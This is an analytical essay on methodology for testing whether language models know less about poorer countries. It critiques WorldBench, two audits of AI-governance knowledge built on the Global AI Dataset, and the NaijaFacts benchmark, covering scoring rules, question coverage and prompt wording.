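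The most serious difficulty is that facts, unlike people, do not come in natural units. Chad has a definite number of inhabitants, but the number of facts about its AI policy depends on how they are divided. A law might count as one fact, or as forty if each clause counts separately. Until someone chooses the units, nobody can calculate what share of the facts a test has left out. Linn acknowledged that some would call it hopeless to define a domain completely except in trivial cases.

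This objection seems right for knowledge in general, so claims about such knowledge have to rest on similar results from many different tests rather than on one representative sample. For narrower claims, testers can choose the units, such as every provision in a named register of AI laws or every question about a country that users put to a chatbot in a given month. Kawano and colleagues similarly treat the conversations that a deployed system has handled over a period as a finite population. Such a population has definite members, and a test based on users' questions would measure how well the model serves those users, although they may ask much more about some countries than others.

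Shweder's worry about communication applies in a different form. One model reads all the questions, so two groups of people can't understand them differently, but a question can still suit one country better than another. "When did the government publish its national AI strategy?" only makes sense if the government has published one. In a country that regulates AI through its telecommunications ministry and has never published a strategy, the question misses most of what there is to know, even though the tester uses the same wording for every country. Bennis and Medin's point about tasks that psychologists had refined on American students applies too, since a template written with European or American institutions in mind will fit those institutions best.

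A narrow range of topics may also do no harm. On the causal account of generalisation, a narrow sample misleads only if it differs from the target in something that affects the result. If a model's accuracy falls by the same amount from rich to poor countries on every topic, ten topics will measure the gap as well as a thousand. Critics of a country test therefore need to do more than point out how few topics it covers, just as critics of psychology needed to do more than count participants. They can start by breaking down the test's results by topic. If the gap is 2 points for literacy and 30 for AI legislation, the average gap depends heavily on which topics the tester included. If the gap is about the same for all ten topics, that is some reason to expect it on similar topics, but much less reason to expect it on very different ones.

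## Tests that ask the same World Bank questions about nearly every country

The World Bank, a development organisation, publishes yearly statistics on nearly every country. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) used these statistics to apply the matched design, asking 20 language models from 2023 for the same figures about each country. The models made their largest errors on the poorest countries. Many later studies build on this result, so it matters how much of the gap comes from what the models knew and how much from the way the researchers asked for and scored the figures.

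### Questions and scores

WorldBench uses 11 indicators: population, GDP, GDP per worker, unemployment, maternal mortality, women's share of seats in parliament, education spending, access to electricity, agricultural land, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of energy from renewable sources. On average, each has figures for 202 countries, which makes 2,225 questions per model. Every prompt begins with an instruction to reply with a number only and an example about Switzerland. A program then extracts the number from the model's reply, and the score is its relative error:

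error = |model's answer − official figure| ÷ the larger of the two

If a country officially has 20 million inhabitants and the model answers 25 million, the error is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. An answer of 16 million also has an error of 0.2 (4 ÷ 20). The error depends only on the ratio between the two numbers, so the measure works for populations in the millions as well as for unemployment rates below 10 percent. An answer ten times too high has an error of 0.9, and one a hundred times too high has an error of 0.99. Because the error never exceeds 1, a few absurd answers cannot dominate an average.

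### The gap between rich and poor countries

Across all models and indicators, the mean error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.346 for high-income countries and 0.480 for low-income ones. Errors varied more between individual countries, with the highest nearly three times the lowest. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income.

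Even randomly chosen groups of countries will show some gap between the best and the worst group. To measure this gap, Moayeri and colleagues randomly sorted the countries into seven groups, the number of World Bank regions, and into four, the number of income groups, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. For nearly every model, the gaps between actual regions and between actual income groups were far larger than the random ones. This comparison is more convincing for income than for region, because the World Bank's North America contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and three countries can easily have an unusual average. But Bermuda was an outlier that made the region look worse, and the gaps grew when Moayeri and colleagues used medians.

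The order of the groups was also largely consistent across models. High-income countries had the lowest error for 95 percent of the models, and low-income countries had the highest for 90 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of any region for 75 percent. The order was similar for most individual indicators.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text plays a large role, but their data do not establish a cause. The models' error for a country had little relation to its population or total GDP, but was moderately lower where output per worker was higher (a correlation of about −0.40). The models had probably seen World Bank figures for all countries during training, since they sometimes named the World Bank as their source. The 650 replies that mentioned it had a mean error of 0.465 and were no more accurate than the rest.

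### What a model answers when it does not know

Questions with identical wording can be harder for some countries than for others. A model that has not learned a figure can still guess, and the instruction to reply with only a number encourages guessing. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model that always answered 100 percent would make almost no errors on rich countries. The scoring rule can also give the same small miss a larger error for some countries. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a rich country emits 10 tonnes and the model answers 10.1, the error is about 0.01. For maternal mortality, the same miss produces a larger error for rich countries, because their figures are very small.

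One of WorldBench's checks suggests that guessing contributed a good deal to the gap. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the Swiss example in the prompt with one about Colombia or Mali and retested the open models, leaving out the commercial ones to save money.

| Country in the example | Mean error, high-income countries | Mean error, low-income countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
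| Colombia | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
| Mali | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

With Mali as the example, the income gap fell by more than half, and so did the gap in medians, though Moayeri and colleagues describe the disparity as "slightly reduced". Sub-Saharan Africa was also no longer the worst region. A model unsure of a figure probably picks one close to the example, so Swiss figures shift its guesses towards values that suit rich countries. Low-income countries still had the highest error with all three examples, which supports the claim that a gap exists, but its size in these models depended heavily on one line of the prompt. A tester could reduce this problem by giving no example or by rotating examples from countries at every income level.

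### Eleven indicators and the missing answers

The original WEIRD complaint about missing populations barely applies to WorldBench, which includes nearly every country. Its sample of indicators is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues chose them by hand, partly to cover several subjects and partly because people without training in development economics can understand them. Familiar statistics probably appear in news reports and encyclopedias more often than technical ones, which may make them easier for the models, but the gap could be either wider or narrower on less familiar ones.

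Gaps between income groups were larger than the random ones on almost every indicator, which is a good reason to expect a gap on similar World Bank statistics. The gaps were especially large for carbon dioxide, renewable energy and unemployment, so a different choice of 11 indicators could have changed the average a lot. None of the indicators covers the content of a law or the powers of a public agency, so the results are only weak evidence for a gap of the same size in knowledge about governance.

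Some answers are also missing, because the program dropped the 11.1 percent of replies from which it did not obtain a number. Moayeri and colleagues read 450 of the dropped replies and found that 85 percent contained no usable number, for instance because the model had declined to answer. If the models failed to answer much more often about poor countries, counting the missing answers as errors would widen the gap. Dropping replies is reasonable for measuring the error in the figures users receive, but it hides how often users receive no figure at all.

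### Other kinds of fact

Studies of other subjects have found similar gaps. Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, asked mostly older models which country a city is in and found weaker coverage of several African, Eastern European and Middle Eastern regions. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and models' scores rose with a region's GDP and human development. Its questions come from Wikipedia's retrospective pages on past years, so it leaves out regions where those pages are missing or list few events, and models may well do worst on those. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model tested was more accurate at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*,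 tested models from 2026 on official statistics and found a large gap between Nigeria and two rich countries.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers of the evidence on general-purpose AI, states that models recall facts about lower-income countries less accurately, and it lists WorldBench among its references. The evidence supports this as a general pattern. But WorldBench's numbers are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models, because the models it tested are three years old and most were small even then.

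### When the official figure is uncertain

WorldBench treats the World Bank's figures as correct. Some of them are estimates, and other organisations may publish different values for the same quantity. If the figures for poor countries are less certain, part of the measured gap could come from errors in those figures.

How an official error affects a model's score depends on its training data. Suppose a country has 24 million inhabitants but its statistical office reports 20 million. If every website repeats the official number, the model will probably answer 20 million and score an error of zero, although its answer is wrong. If some websites use another estimate of 24 million and the model has learned that one, its error is about 0.17, although its answer is right. A wrong figure that every source copies therefore adds nothing to the measured error, but competing estimates and later revisions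 do.

This effect is limited because replacing one official figure with another cannot change a model's error by more than the relative error between the two figures. The income gap in WorldBench is 0.134. If the rich countries' figures were exact, the poor countries' figures would need an average relative error of at least 0.134 to explain the whole gap, and the models' answers would have to be much closer to the more accurate figures than to the World Bank's. That seems unlikely for all 11 indicators together, but smaller errors could explain part of the gap.

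A related problem is that some figures change quickly. To include as many countries as possible, Moayeri and colleagues averaged the World Bank figures available for the three most recent years, so the reference is sometimes a single year's value and sometimes a mean of three. They compared these averages with figures for individual years from 2018 to 2022. The average difference was 0.056, ranging from 0.006 for agricultural land to 0.103 for women in parliament. They argue that such changes should not distort the comparison because they occur in all countries. This holds only if the changes are about equally large in rich and poor countries, which readers cannot check because the published averages combine the two.

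Another of their checks is a better defence. They named a year in the question and scored the answer against that year's figure. Without GPT-4, which they left out because of its cost, the gap between low-income and high-income countries was 0.147 for 2016, 0.133 for 2021, and 0.141 when the question named no year. The 2016 figures had been public for years when the models came out, so confusion about the year or outdated knowledge explains little of the gap.

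Naming a year in the question does not help when two organisations publish different figures for that year. Moayeri and colleagues mention this possibility without estimating how much it matters. Afolabi and colleagues take each indicator from a single source for all countries, which makes the marking consistent, but a model can still lose points for giving a figure from another respectable source. Testers could instead collect the competing figures for each country and accept any answer within their range. If that greatly narrowed the gap in scores between rich and poor countries, uncertain statistics would explain much of the gap.

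### Retrieval and web search

The questions so far have tested what models recall from training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and uses their text to write its answer, as chatbots do when they search the web. WorldBench tested one Cohere model with and without internet retrieval. Retrieval cut the model's mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and its income gap from 0.15 to 0.02, which is about the gap that a random grouping of countries would give.

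This striking result comes from a single model. A mean error of 0.231 is also high for a system that could look the figures up, and every model in the study, including this one, still had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. World Bank statistics are also easier to look up than many other facts, because one website offers the same table for every country. For many other facts, the right document is harder to find for some countries than for others.

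A model may fail to use the right document even when it is given one. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) tested this by asking six models multiple-choice questions about 2,135 companies from 15 stock indices, including those of the United States, Brazil and Ghana. In one condition, the models also received the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia page. Havaldar and Santus conclude that correct text raises accuracy but does not close the gaps between markets.

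Their detailed results are more mixed. On founding years, GPT-5 was right about 93 percent of the time in its weakest group of markets without the paragraph, so there was almost no gap to close. With the paragraph, it was right 98 percent of the time. The small model Llama 8B scored between 13 and 40 percent even though the paragraph contained the year. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so the model appears not to have used the text at all.

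The paragraph made almost no difference to any model on questions about a company's industry. Havaldar and Santus had assumed, without checking, that every paragraph mentioned the industry, so some may not have contained the answer. For the other topics, they kept only questions whose answer appeared in the paragraph. This removed 73 percent of the headquarters questions for Ghana but only 19 percent for the United States, so the remaining questions may no longer be equally hard in the two markets. The study gives good evidence that weak models fail to use correct text, but much less evidence that strong models fail to do so more often for poorer markets.

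In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 study of chatbots with live search, the four best systems each scored above 90 percent on questions about the previous day's events. Across the systems, accuracy was 79 percent for Hindi and between 89 and 91 percent for every other region. Because "Hindi" refers to both a language and a region here, the difference may come from the language of the questions or from the coverage of Indian news.

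To see what such searches find, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked four models and three search engines about 1,901 recent events in nine countries. For people searching from inside the country in its main language, 41.3 percent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic, and the models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Countries with more registered websites generally had a higher domestic share. These results show that the web that search draws on is uneven across countries. Kerche and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a foreign newspaper can report a local event accurately.

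Language models also make errors when giving official figures for rich countries. *StatGPT*, by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2026), reports that chatbots often give plausible but wrong statistics. In one of their experiments, described in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), they entered the same request ten times for growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large, rich economies. They propose a system in which the language model translates the user's question into a query and an official database returns the figure. This should work as well for Chad as for France if the database has a figure for both.

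## Two audits of what models know about AI governance

The World Bank has population and GDP figures for nearly every country, but figures on AI are much less complete and mostly cover rich countries. Both 2026 audits of language models' knowledge of AI governance used the same database of AI figures. In February, their author concluded that a language model had less knowledge about the Global South than about the Global North. In June, the author tested four larger models and found them more accurate on the Global South.

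### The Global AI Dataset and its empty cells

The database is the Global AI Dataset (GAID). Its author, a quantitative social scientist, began building it in November 2025 after finding it tedious to download AI statistics from separate websites and merge them by hand. The first version combined three sources, including Stanford University's AI Index and the AI policy observatory of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The second version, published in January 2026, added eight more, including patent counts from the World Intellectual Property Organization, figures on AI models from the research group Epoch AI, and a World Bank index of digital government. It covers 227 countries and territories and, by the June audit's count, 24,453 indicators.

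Most of this database is empty. The June audit used 18 indicators and six years, so a complete grid for 227 countries would have 24,516 cells. GAID had values for about 2,990 of them, or 12 percent. Many of the gaps come from the original sources. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2024) presents Stanford's system for comparing countries' AI activity, which covers 36 countries. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, the yearly report of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), counts how often parliaments mention AI. The researchers tried to include every country but found usable records for only 80.

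A cell can also be empty because there was nothing to count. GAID has figures for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a country's AI models, for only 22 countries. In most of the others, probably no one had released a model that Epoch AI tracks, so the true value is close to zero. By contrast, the share of Chadian companies that suffered a computer security breach is missing because nobody has measured it. A tester who uses only the filled cells therefore leaves out some very easy questions as well as some that nobody could mark.

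### The February audit

The author carried out the February audit during a two-day hackathon as a pilot for a larger project. The audit consisted of 1,704 questions to Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, about the 2025 values of eight metrics in 213 countries and territories. The metrics included the government's AI readiness score, the number of AI patents granted, and the power of the country's best computing hardware.

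Only 11.4 percent of the answers, about 194 for 213 countries, contained a number or a fact. This share, which the author called the "knowledge rate", was above 25 percent for the easiest metric and about 5 percent for AI readiness, patents and hardware, where the model refused roughly half to two-thirds of the time. Refusals most outnumbered numerical answers in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the island states of Oceania. The author concluded that the model was more informative about high-income countries, especially Western democracies, and warned that policymakers who relied on such systems could deepen "digital colonisation".

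The author acknowledged that nobody had checked the numbers and that a model might lack data for 2025. The second problem undermines the whole measurement. This model's training data ends in March 2023, 21 months before 2025 began, according to a table in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) that cites Meta's documentation. The model could not have learned any of the requested figures, so any number it gave was an older value, a projection or a guess.

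The best reply to such a question is to decline or to give an earlier figure with its year. Under the audit's measure, however, a model that guesses two figures for Germany and refuses every question about Chad counts as knowing more about Germany.

The February audit therefore measured when the model refuses to answer. Refusals may still depend partly on knowledge, since a model trained on many German statistics may be more likely to produce another. They also depend on how the developer trained the model to respond when it is unsure, and on the wording of the question. To separate knowledge from these other influences, a tester would have to ask about a year well before the training data ended, such as 2020, and check the answers.

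The results for individual countries are also very noisy, because each country received only eight questions. Suppose all countries were alike and every answer had an 11.4 percent chance of containing a number. The chance that a given country got three or more numbers would be

1 − 0.886⁸ − 8 × 0.114 × 0.886⁷ − 28 × 0.114² × 0.886⁶ ≈ 0.053

The three subtracted terms are the chances of getting no numbers, exactly one and exactly two. Across 213 countries, about 11 would get three or more by luck, and about 81 would get none. Some metrics drew numbers more often than others, but allowing for that hardly changes the result. A list of the best-known countries would therefore include many that were there by luck.

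Angola appears on both the audit's list of the countries with the most refusals and its list of the best-known countries. This is arithmetically possible, since a country with three numbers and five refusals would score high on both, but it suggests that the rankings do little to separate countries the model knows from those it doesn't.

Averages for whole regions are more reliable. A region of 48 countries has 384 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the answers are independent. The regional differences in how often one small model refused to answer may therefore be real.

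### The June audit

The June audit corrected the most serious faults. It covered 2010, 2013, 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and compared the models' answers with GAID's figures. It left out 2024 because the training data of two of the models ended during or before that year. The models were Mistral Large 3 from France, Llama 4 Maverick from the United States, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B from China. The developers of all four publish the model weights, so other researchers can run the same versions.

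A typical question named a data source and asked for one indicator in one country and year, adding that the model should give a specific number if it had the information. The author put each question in three wordings to all four models. With 2,990 values to ask about, that made 35,880 questions. A program then sorted the answers into five categories:

- **Verified accuracy:** a number within 10 percent of GAID's value.
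- **Confident fabrication:** a number outside that range.
- **Honest refusal:** a statement that the model does not know.
- **Qualitative hedging:** a description without a number, such as that the country publishes relatively little AI research.
- **Misattribution:** an answer about a different country, year or indicator.

"Confident fabrication" is a harsh name for the second category, which is safer to read as "wrong number". If the correct value is 100, answers of 112 and 5,000 both go in this category, and the program did not measure how confident the model was.

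Overall, 27.4 percent of the answers were correct and 71.8 percent were wrong numbers. Refusals had fallen to less than one answer in a thousand. The author suggests that large models hardly ever decline factual questions, so users get no warning when a figure is wrong. Even Mistral Large 3, the most accurate of the four, gave wrong numbers 61.2 percent of the time. These results are good evidence that people should check any statistics about AI that these models give from memory, whatever one concludes about the comparison between regions.

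The regional comparison went against the author's own hypothesis. Every model was more accurate on the Global South:

| Model | Correct, Global North | Correct, Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.7% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 25.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 15.9% |

The models answered 35.1 percent of questions correctly for Africa, 30.2 percent for the Americas, 28.1 percent for Asia, 24.4 percent for Europe and 23.5 percent for Oceania.

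The author then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors together affect the chance of an outcome. In simplified form, the model was

log-odds of a wrong number = constant + region + language model + year + theme + country

The odds are the chance of a wrong number divided by the chance of any other answer. "Theme" means one of the eight headings, such as Regulation and Safety, that the author used to sort the indicators, based on the programme of a 2026 conference on responsible AI. The country term allows each country to be somewhat easier or harder than its region. With these factors taken into account, the odds of a wrong number for Africa were 0.52 times those for Europe, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.71. If a model gave wrong numbers for Europe 75 percent of the time, this ratio would mean it gave them for Africa about 61 percent of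 the time. The odds for the Americas were also lower, at 0.66 times those for Europe, while the odds for Asia and Oceania did not clearly differ from Europe's.

The South's advantage was 12 points for the Chinese models and 10 points for the Western ones. This two-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the author rightly drew no conclusion from it.

The two audits contradict each other less than their main findings suggest. One counted how often a small model gave any number at all, and the other counted how often larger models gave the right number, on mostly different indicators and in different years. The reversal still needs an explanation, because the June result also conflicts with WorldBench, which did check its answers and found the largest errors for the poorest countries.

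### Which countries got which questions

WorldBench asked about the same 11 statistics nearly everywhere. In the June audit, the number of countries varied enormously from one indicator to the next:

| Indicator | Theme | Countries with data |
|---|---|---|
| Digital government maturity | Adoption | 198 |
| AI publications | Transparency | 171 |
| Citation impact of AI publications | Transparency | 171 |
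| AI laws passed | Regulation | 124 |
| Business skills of online learners | Adoption | 119 |
| AI patents | Transparency | 115 |
| Mentions of AI in parliament | Accountability | 80 |
| Technology skills of online learners | Adoption | 69 |
| Security breaches, all companies | Security | 36 |
| Security breaches, IT and communications companies | Security | 36 |
| National AI strategy published | Regulation | 35 |
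| People whom AI products make nervous | Ethics | 35 |
| People who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI | Ethics | 34 |
| Companies that analyse big data | Adoption | 34 |
| Size of AI models released | Safety | 25 |
| Training compute of AI models released | Safety | 22 |
| Women among computer science graduates | Fairness | 21 |
| Women among computer science doctorates | Fairness | 16 |

Ten of the 18 indicators cover 36 countries or fewer. The security figures come almost entirely from OECD members, most of them European, so the questions covered security breaches in Belgium but hardly ever in Kenya. The theme names are also poor guides to the content, since a country's patent filings have little to do with transparency and the size of its AI models has little to do with safety.

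The author mainly attributes the reversal to this uneven coverage. Figures for compute and model size exist mostly for a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and the models got only 1.8 percent of the questions about these figures right. If the North received a larger share of these hard questions, the reversal could result from the mix of questions.

The explanation is plausible, but the two compute indicators can explain only a small part of the gap between the Global North and South. Llama 4 Maverick answered 342 questions on them, but these included three wordings of each question, so they tested only 114 of GAID's values, about 4 percent of the total. The overall and regional scores imply that about 1,300 of the 2,990 values concerned the North. If all 114 compute values were among those, removing them would raise the North's accuracy, averaged over the four models, from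 21.4 to 23.2 percent. The South's average was 32.1 percent, so the compute questions account for at most about 2 of the roughly 11 points between the two regions. The real share is probably smaller, since China usually counts as part of the Global South.

The regression gives a similar result. The Safety theme contains only the two compute indicators, so its theme term already adjusts for their difficulty. The odds of a wrong number were still about half as high for Africa as for Europe.

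If coverage explains the reversal, the effect must therefore come mainly from the other indicators, and in the regression it must come from differences within themes, which is quite possible. Judging by the countries and years that GAID covers, the ten narrow indicators supplied at most about 930 of the values, but if nearly all of those concerned the North, they would make up about 70 percent of the questions about the North. The Adoption theme combines an index of digital government, available for 198 countries, with companies' use of big data, available for 34. If the models do better on the index, African countries will look better known within that theme, because they have the index and not the company data. A separate term for each indicator could correct this, but a term for theme cannot.

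Still, nobody has shown that the narrow indicators are generally harder. After the regression's adjustments, the questions on women in computer science, which cover the fewest countries, were slightly easier than those on publications and patents, though the difference was not clear-cut. The published results give accuracy by region and by theme but don't compare regions within a single indicator, so the effect of uneven coverage remains plausible but unconfirmed.

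The same problem affects two of the audit's other findings. Accuracy was 30.7 percent for 2010 and 25.3 percent for 2016, but the mix of questions also changed, because some indicators exist only for certain years and different countries may have data for different years. The author also used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measurements, on a table of accuracy for 177 countries and 18 indicators. Explaining 90 percent of the variation took 15 dimensions, and the author inferred that geographic bias is spread over many dimensions. Well over half of that table must have been empty, since so many indicators cover so few countries. The standard method needs a value in every cell, and filling the gaps with averages, for example, will make related indicators look unrelated. The table is too sparse to show whether one general bias affects all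 the subjects.

### Whether the 10 percent rule favours small numbers

The author's other explanation concerns the scoring. An answer is correct if

|answer − GAID's value| ÷ GAID's value ≤ 0.10

According to the author, this rule favours countries with small values, many of them in the Global South. In the author's example, a model answers 40 for a poor country with 44 AI publications and 12,000 for the United States, which has 15,000. The rule accepts only the first answer.

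But the first answer is better. It is off by 4 out of 44, or 9 percent, while the second is off by 3,000 out of 15,000, or 20 percent. If the model had also been 9 percent too low for the United States, it would have answered about 13,600 and scored a point. A proportional rule requires the same relative precision for every country.

The rule is stricter for very small counts. If a country has four patents, the accepted range is 3.6 to 4.4, so 4 is the only correct answer. For a country with 15,000 publications, any number from 13,500 to 16,500 is accepted.

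A better version of the author's argument is that small counts can be easier to get right because there are fewer plausible answers, even though the scoring rule gives them no special allowance. Suppose a model knows only that a country has very few patents and picks 0, 1, 2 or 3 at random. If the true number is one of these, the model will be right a quarter of the time. If it knows only that another country has between 10,000 and 100,000 publications, and picks a number from that range with each doubling equally likely (10,000 to 20,000 or 20,000 to 40,000, for example), it will land within 10 percent of the true figure about 9 percent of the time.

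### Zeros, yes-or-no answers and other easy guesses

Zero is the easiest number to guess, and some of the audit's indicators are zero for many countries. Stanford HAI examined AI legislation in 128 countries and found that 15 of them together passed 28 AI laws in 2023, while the other 113 passed none. Eleven of the 15 were European, counting Russia, and none was African.

A model that answered "zero" for each of the 124 countries with this indicator in GAID would therefore be right 88 percent of the time. With no information about any of them, it would get every African country right and eleven European countries wrong.

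This shows that easy answers could produce a southern lead, but the models do not seem to have benefited fully from these zeros. The Regulation theme contains only this indicator and the one on national strategies, and average accuracy on it was 42.2 percent. Even if the models got every strategy question wrong, their accuracy on the questions about laws was at most about 66 percent, well below what always answering "zero" would score. The questions about laws also make up at most 4 percent of the audit, so if easy guesses explain the reversal, most of the effect must come from other questions.

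The three Transparency indicators are the most likely place to look, because they supply at least 43 percent of all the values and cover many countries in both regions. Countries with little AI research will often have only a handful of publications or patents, so their true values are small whole numbers. For citation impact, the obvious guess is 1, because the scale sets the world average at 1. A model that always answers 1 will be correct for any country between about 0.91 and 1.11. How much this helps each region depends on how many of its countries fall in that range. Zeros are also common in the parliamentary data, where 32 of the 80 countries had no recorded mention of AI in 2023.

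The question about national strategies has a yes-or-no answer, which the author recognised as easier than giving a number. GAID has data on it for only 35 countries, in 2019 and 2022. A full record would cover nearly every country and consist mostly of "no". Stanford HAI lists 24 strategies released in 2019 and 6 in 2022, so the 35 countries may be mainly those that had just published one. If so, "yes" is nearly always right, and the question cannot test whether a model can tell countries with a strategy from those without.

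Some of these answers are also less certain than they look. The Stanford report lists Kenya both as having a strategy in place and as still developing one. Its count of laws includes every law that contains the words "artificial intelligence", but only two of the 28 laws from 2023 were mainly about AI, and eight mentioned it in passing. A model could know Belgian AI policy well and still easily miss Belgium's total of five, because that total depends on how Stanford searched.

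When the correct answer is zero, scoring also needs a special rule, because the formula would divide by zero. If the program accepts only an exact match, it must recognise that "the country passed no such laws" means 0. A program that looks only for digits would miss this, which would lower scores mainly for countries without AI laws.

### The effect of question wording

The three wordings in the June audit produced noticeably different results. The direct wording asked for the number. The comparative wording asked how the country had performed relative to its regional average, and the contextual wording placed the question in a short description of a governance analysis.

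| Wording | Correct | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 23.5% | 75.9% |
| Comparative | 31.7% | 67.0% |
| Contextual | 27.1% | 72.4% |

The author suggests that models tend to answer comparative questions in relative terms, which leaves less room for false figures. If models had called a country above or below average instead of giving a number, the share of answers without a number should have grown, but it hardly did. Wrong numbers fell by 8.9 points and correct numbers rose by 8.2, so the models kept giving figures, and the program marked more of them correct.

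One possible reason is that a country's regional average helps the model estimate the size of the figure. Another is that the program may have given credit when any number in the answer was close to GAID's value. Answers to comparative questions often contain two numbers, one for the country and one for the region, so they would have had two chances to be marked correct. Someone could check this by reading a few hundred answers.

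The difference between the direct and comparative wordings is almost as large as the difference between the Global South and the Global North. It is unclear whether the wording affects the regional comparison. Regional averages might be a better hint where neighbouring countries have similar values, which would help models more on some continents than on others. Comparing regions using only the direct questions would avoid this problem.

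### A reanalysis that could decide

The 35,880 existing answers are enough to find out why the South came out ahead, provided that regions are compared within the same indicator and year. This requires replacing the regression's terms for theme and year with a separate term for every combination of indicator and year. Answers about Africa's patents in 2019 would then be compared only with answers about Europe's patents in 2019.

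Most of the ten narrow indicators would add little to such a comparison because they cover few or no southern countries. Leaving them out would still keep at least about 2,000 of the values. If the southern lead disappeared, uneven coverage would explain it. If the lead remained, the next step would be to check how well a guesser with no knowledge of individual countries would have done.

For each indicator, year and region, the analyst could find the single answer that would have been correct most often, such as zero for AI laws in Africa, and use its score as a baseline. The model's skill is then

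skill = (model's accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 70 percent of the questions about the South right, where giving the same answer every time would get 60 percent. Its skill is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25. If it gets 50 percent right for the North, where giving the same answer every time would get 20 percent, its skill is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.38. The model therefore shows more knowledge of the North, even though it scores higher on the South.

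| Explanation | Southern lead within the same indicator and year | Southern lead in skill on those questions |
|---|---|---|
| The North received harder indicators | Disappears | None |
| Southern values are easier to guess | Remains | Disappears |
| The models know these southern figures better | Remains | Remains |

More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case the lead would shrink at each step. The baseline is also hard to beat, because its guess is chosen using the correct answers, and in a small group of countries that choice will partly reflect luck. Where the baseline is 100 percent, as it would be for AI laws in Africa in 2023, the formula is undefined and the question can't measure knowledge.

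Two simpler checks would help. One is to repeat the comparison without zeros, yes-or-no questions and counts below ten, and the other is to change the tolerance to 5, 20 and 50 percent. If the South leads at 10 percent but falls behind at 50, the models are more often exactly right about the South but also more often far off, as one would expect if they were guessing small numbers.

In a project plan published in early 2026, the author had already promised to report results separately for four income groups and to keep countries with plentiful data from dominating the evaluation. The June audit instead divided the world into North and South and pooled indicators with very different coverage.

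## Matched questions about Nigeria, Britain, the United States and the rest of Africa

The June audit could not compare regions fairly because its questions covered different topics in different places. NaijaFacts, the benchmark by Afolabi and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the same 100 questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are about population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. Speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at a Nigerian university wrote the questions in those languages and then translated them into English. Each model received every question for all three countries in all five languages, a total of 1,500 items. The eight models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6, three other large systems and two small ones that their developers had adapted to African languages.

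### Separating language from knowledge

A model that gets a Yoruba question about Nigeria wrong may lack the fact, or it may handle Yoruba badly. Crossing countries with languages helps to tell these apart. Questions about Nigeria in English take away most of the language difficulty, while questions about Britain in Yoruba show what the language costs on facts that the models know more often. Averaged over the eight models, the share of correct answers was:

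| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on Britain and the United States. The three strongest models scored between 66 and 79 percent on those two countries in English. The highest score on Nigeria in any language was 31 percent, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo.

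Scores fell 9 points on questions about Nigeria when the language changed from English to Yoruba, and 22 to 24 points on questions about the other countries. Afolabi and colleagues explain the smaller drop by saying that a model cannot lose knowledge it never had. But the share of correct answers lost was nearly the same everywhere: 44 percent for Nigeria, 44 percent for Britain and 47 percent for the United States. The Nigerian score was also roughly 40 percent of the British one in every language. The country gap therefore narrows in Yoruba when measured in points, but barely changes when measured as a ratio.

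In a further experiment, the researchers kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Accuracy barely changed, and the largest gain was 1.9 points, for Yoruba. They concluded that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yoruba does not know the fact, but their table contradicts this for many answers, because asking the whole question in English raised accuracy from 11.2 to 20.1 percent. The experiment shows that the models' difficulty is not in phrasing an answer in Yoruba, but they may still misunderstand the question or fail to connect it with something they learned in English.

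English is not always the best language for finding out what a model knows, either. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), several models could say in Arabic that Rashed Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, but not in English, Hindi or Swahili. Testing in five languages makes it less likely that NaijaFacts missed knowledge in this way, but models may still recall some Nigerian facts more easily if the questions are worded differently. The finding that models answer far fewer questions about Nigeria correctly, even in English, holds up well.

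### What matching removes and what it leaves

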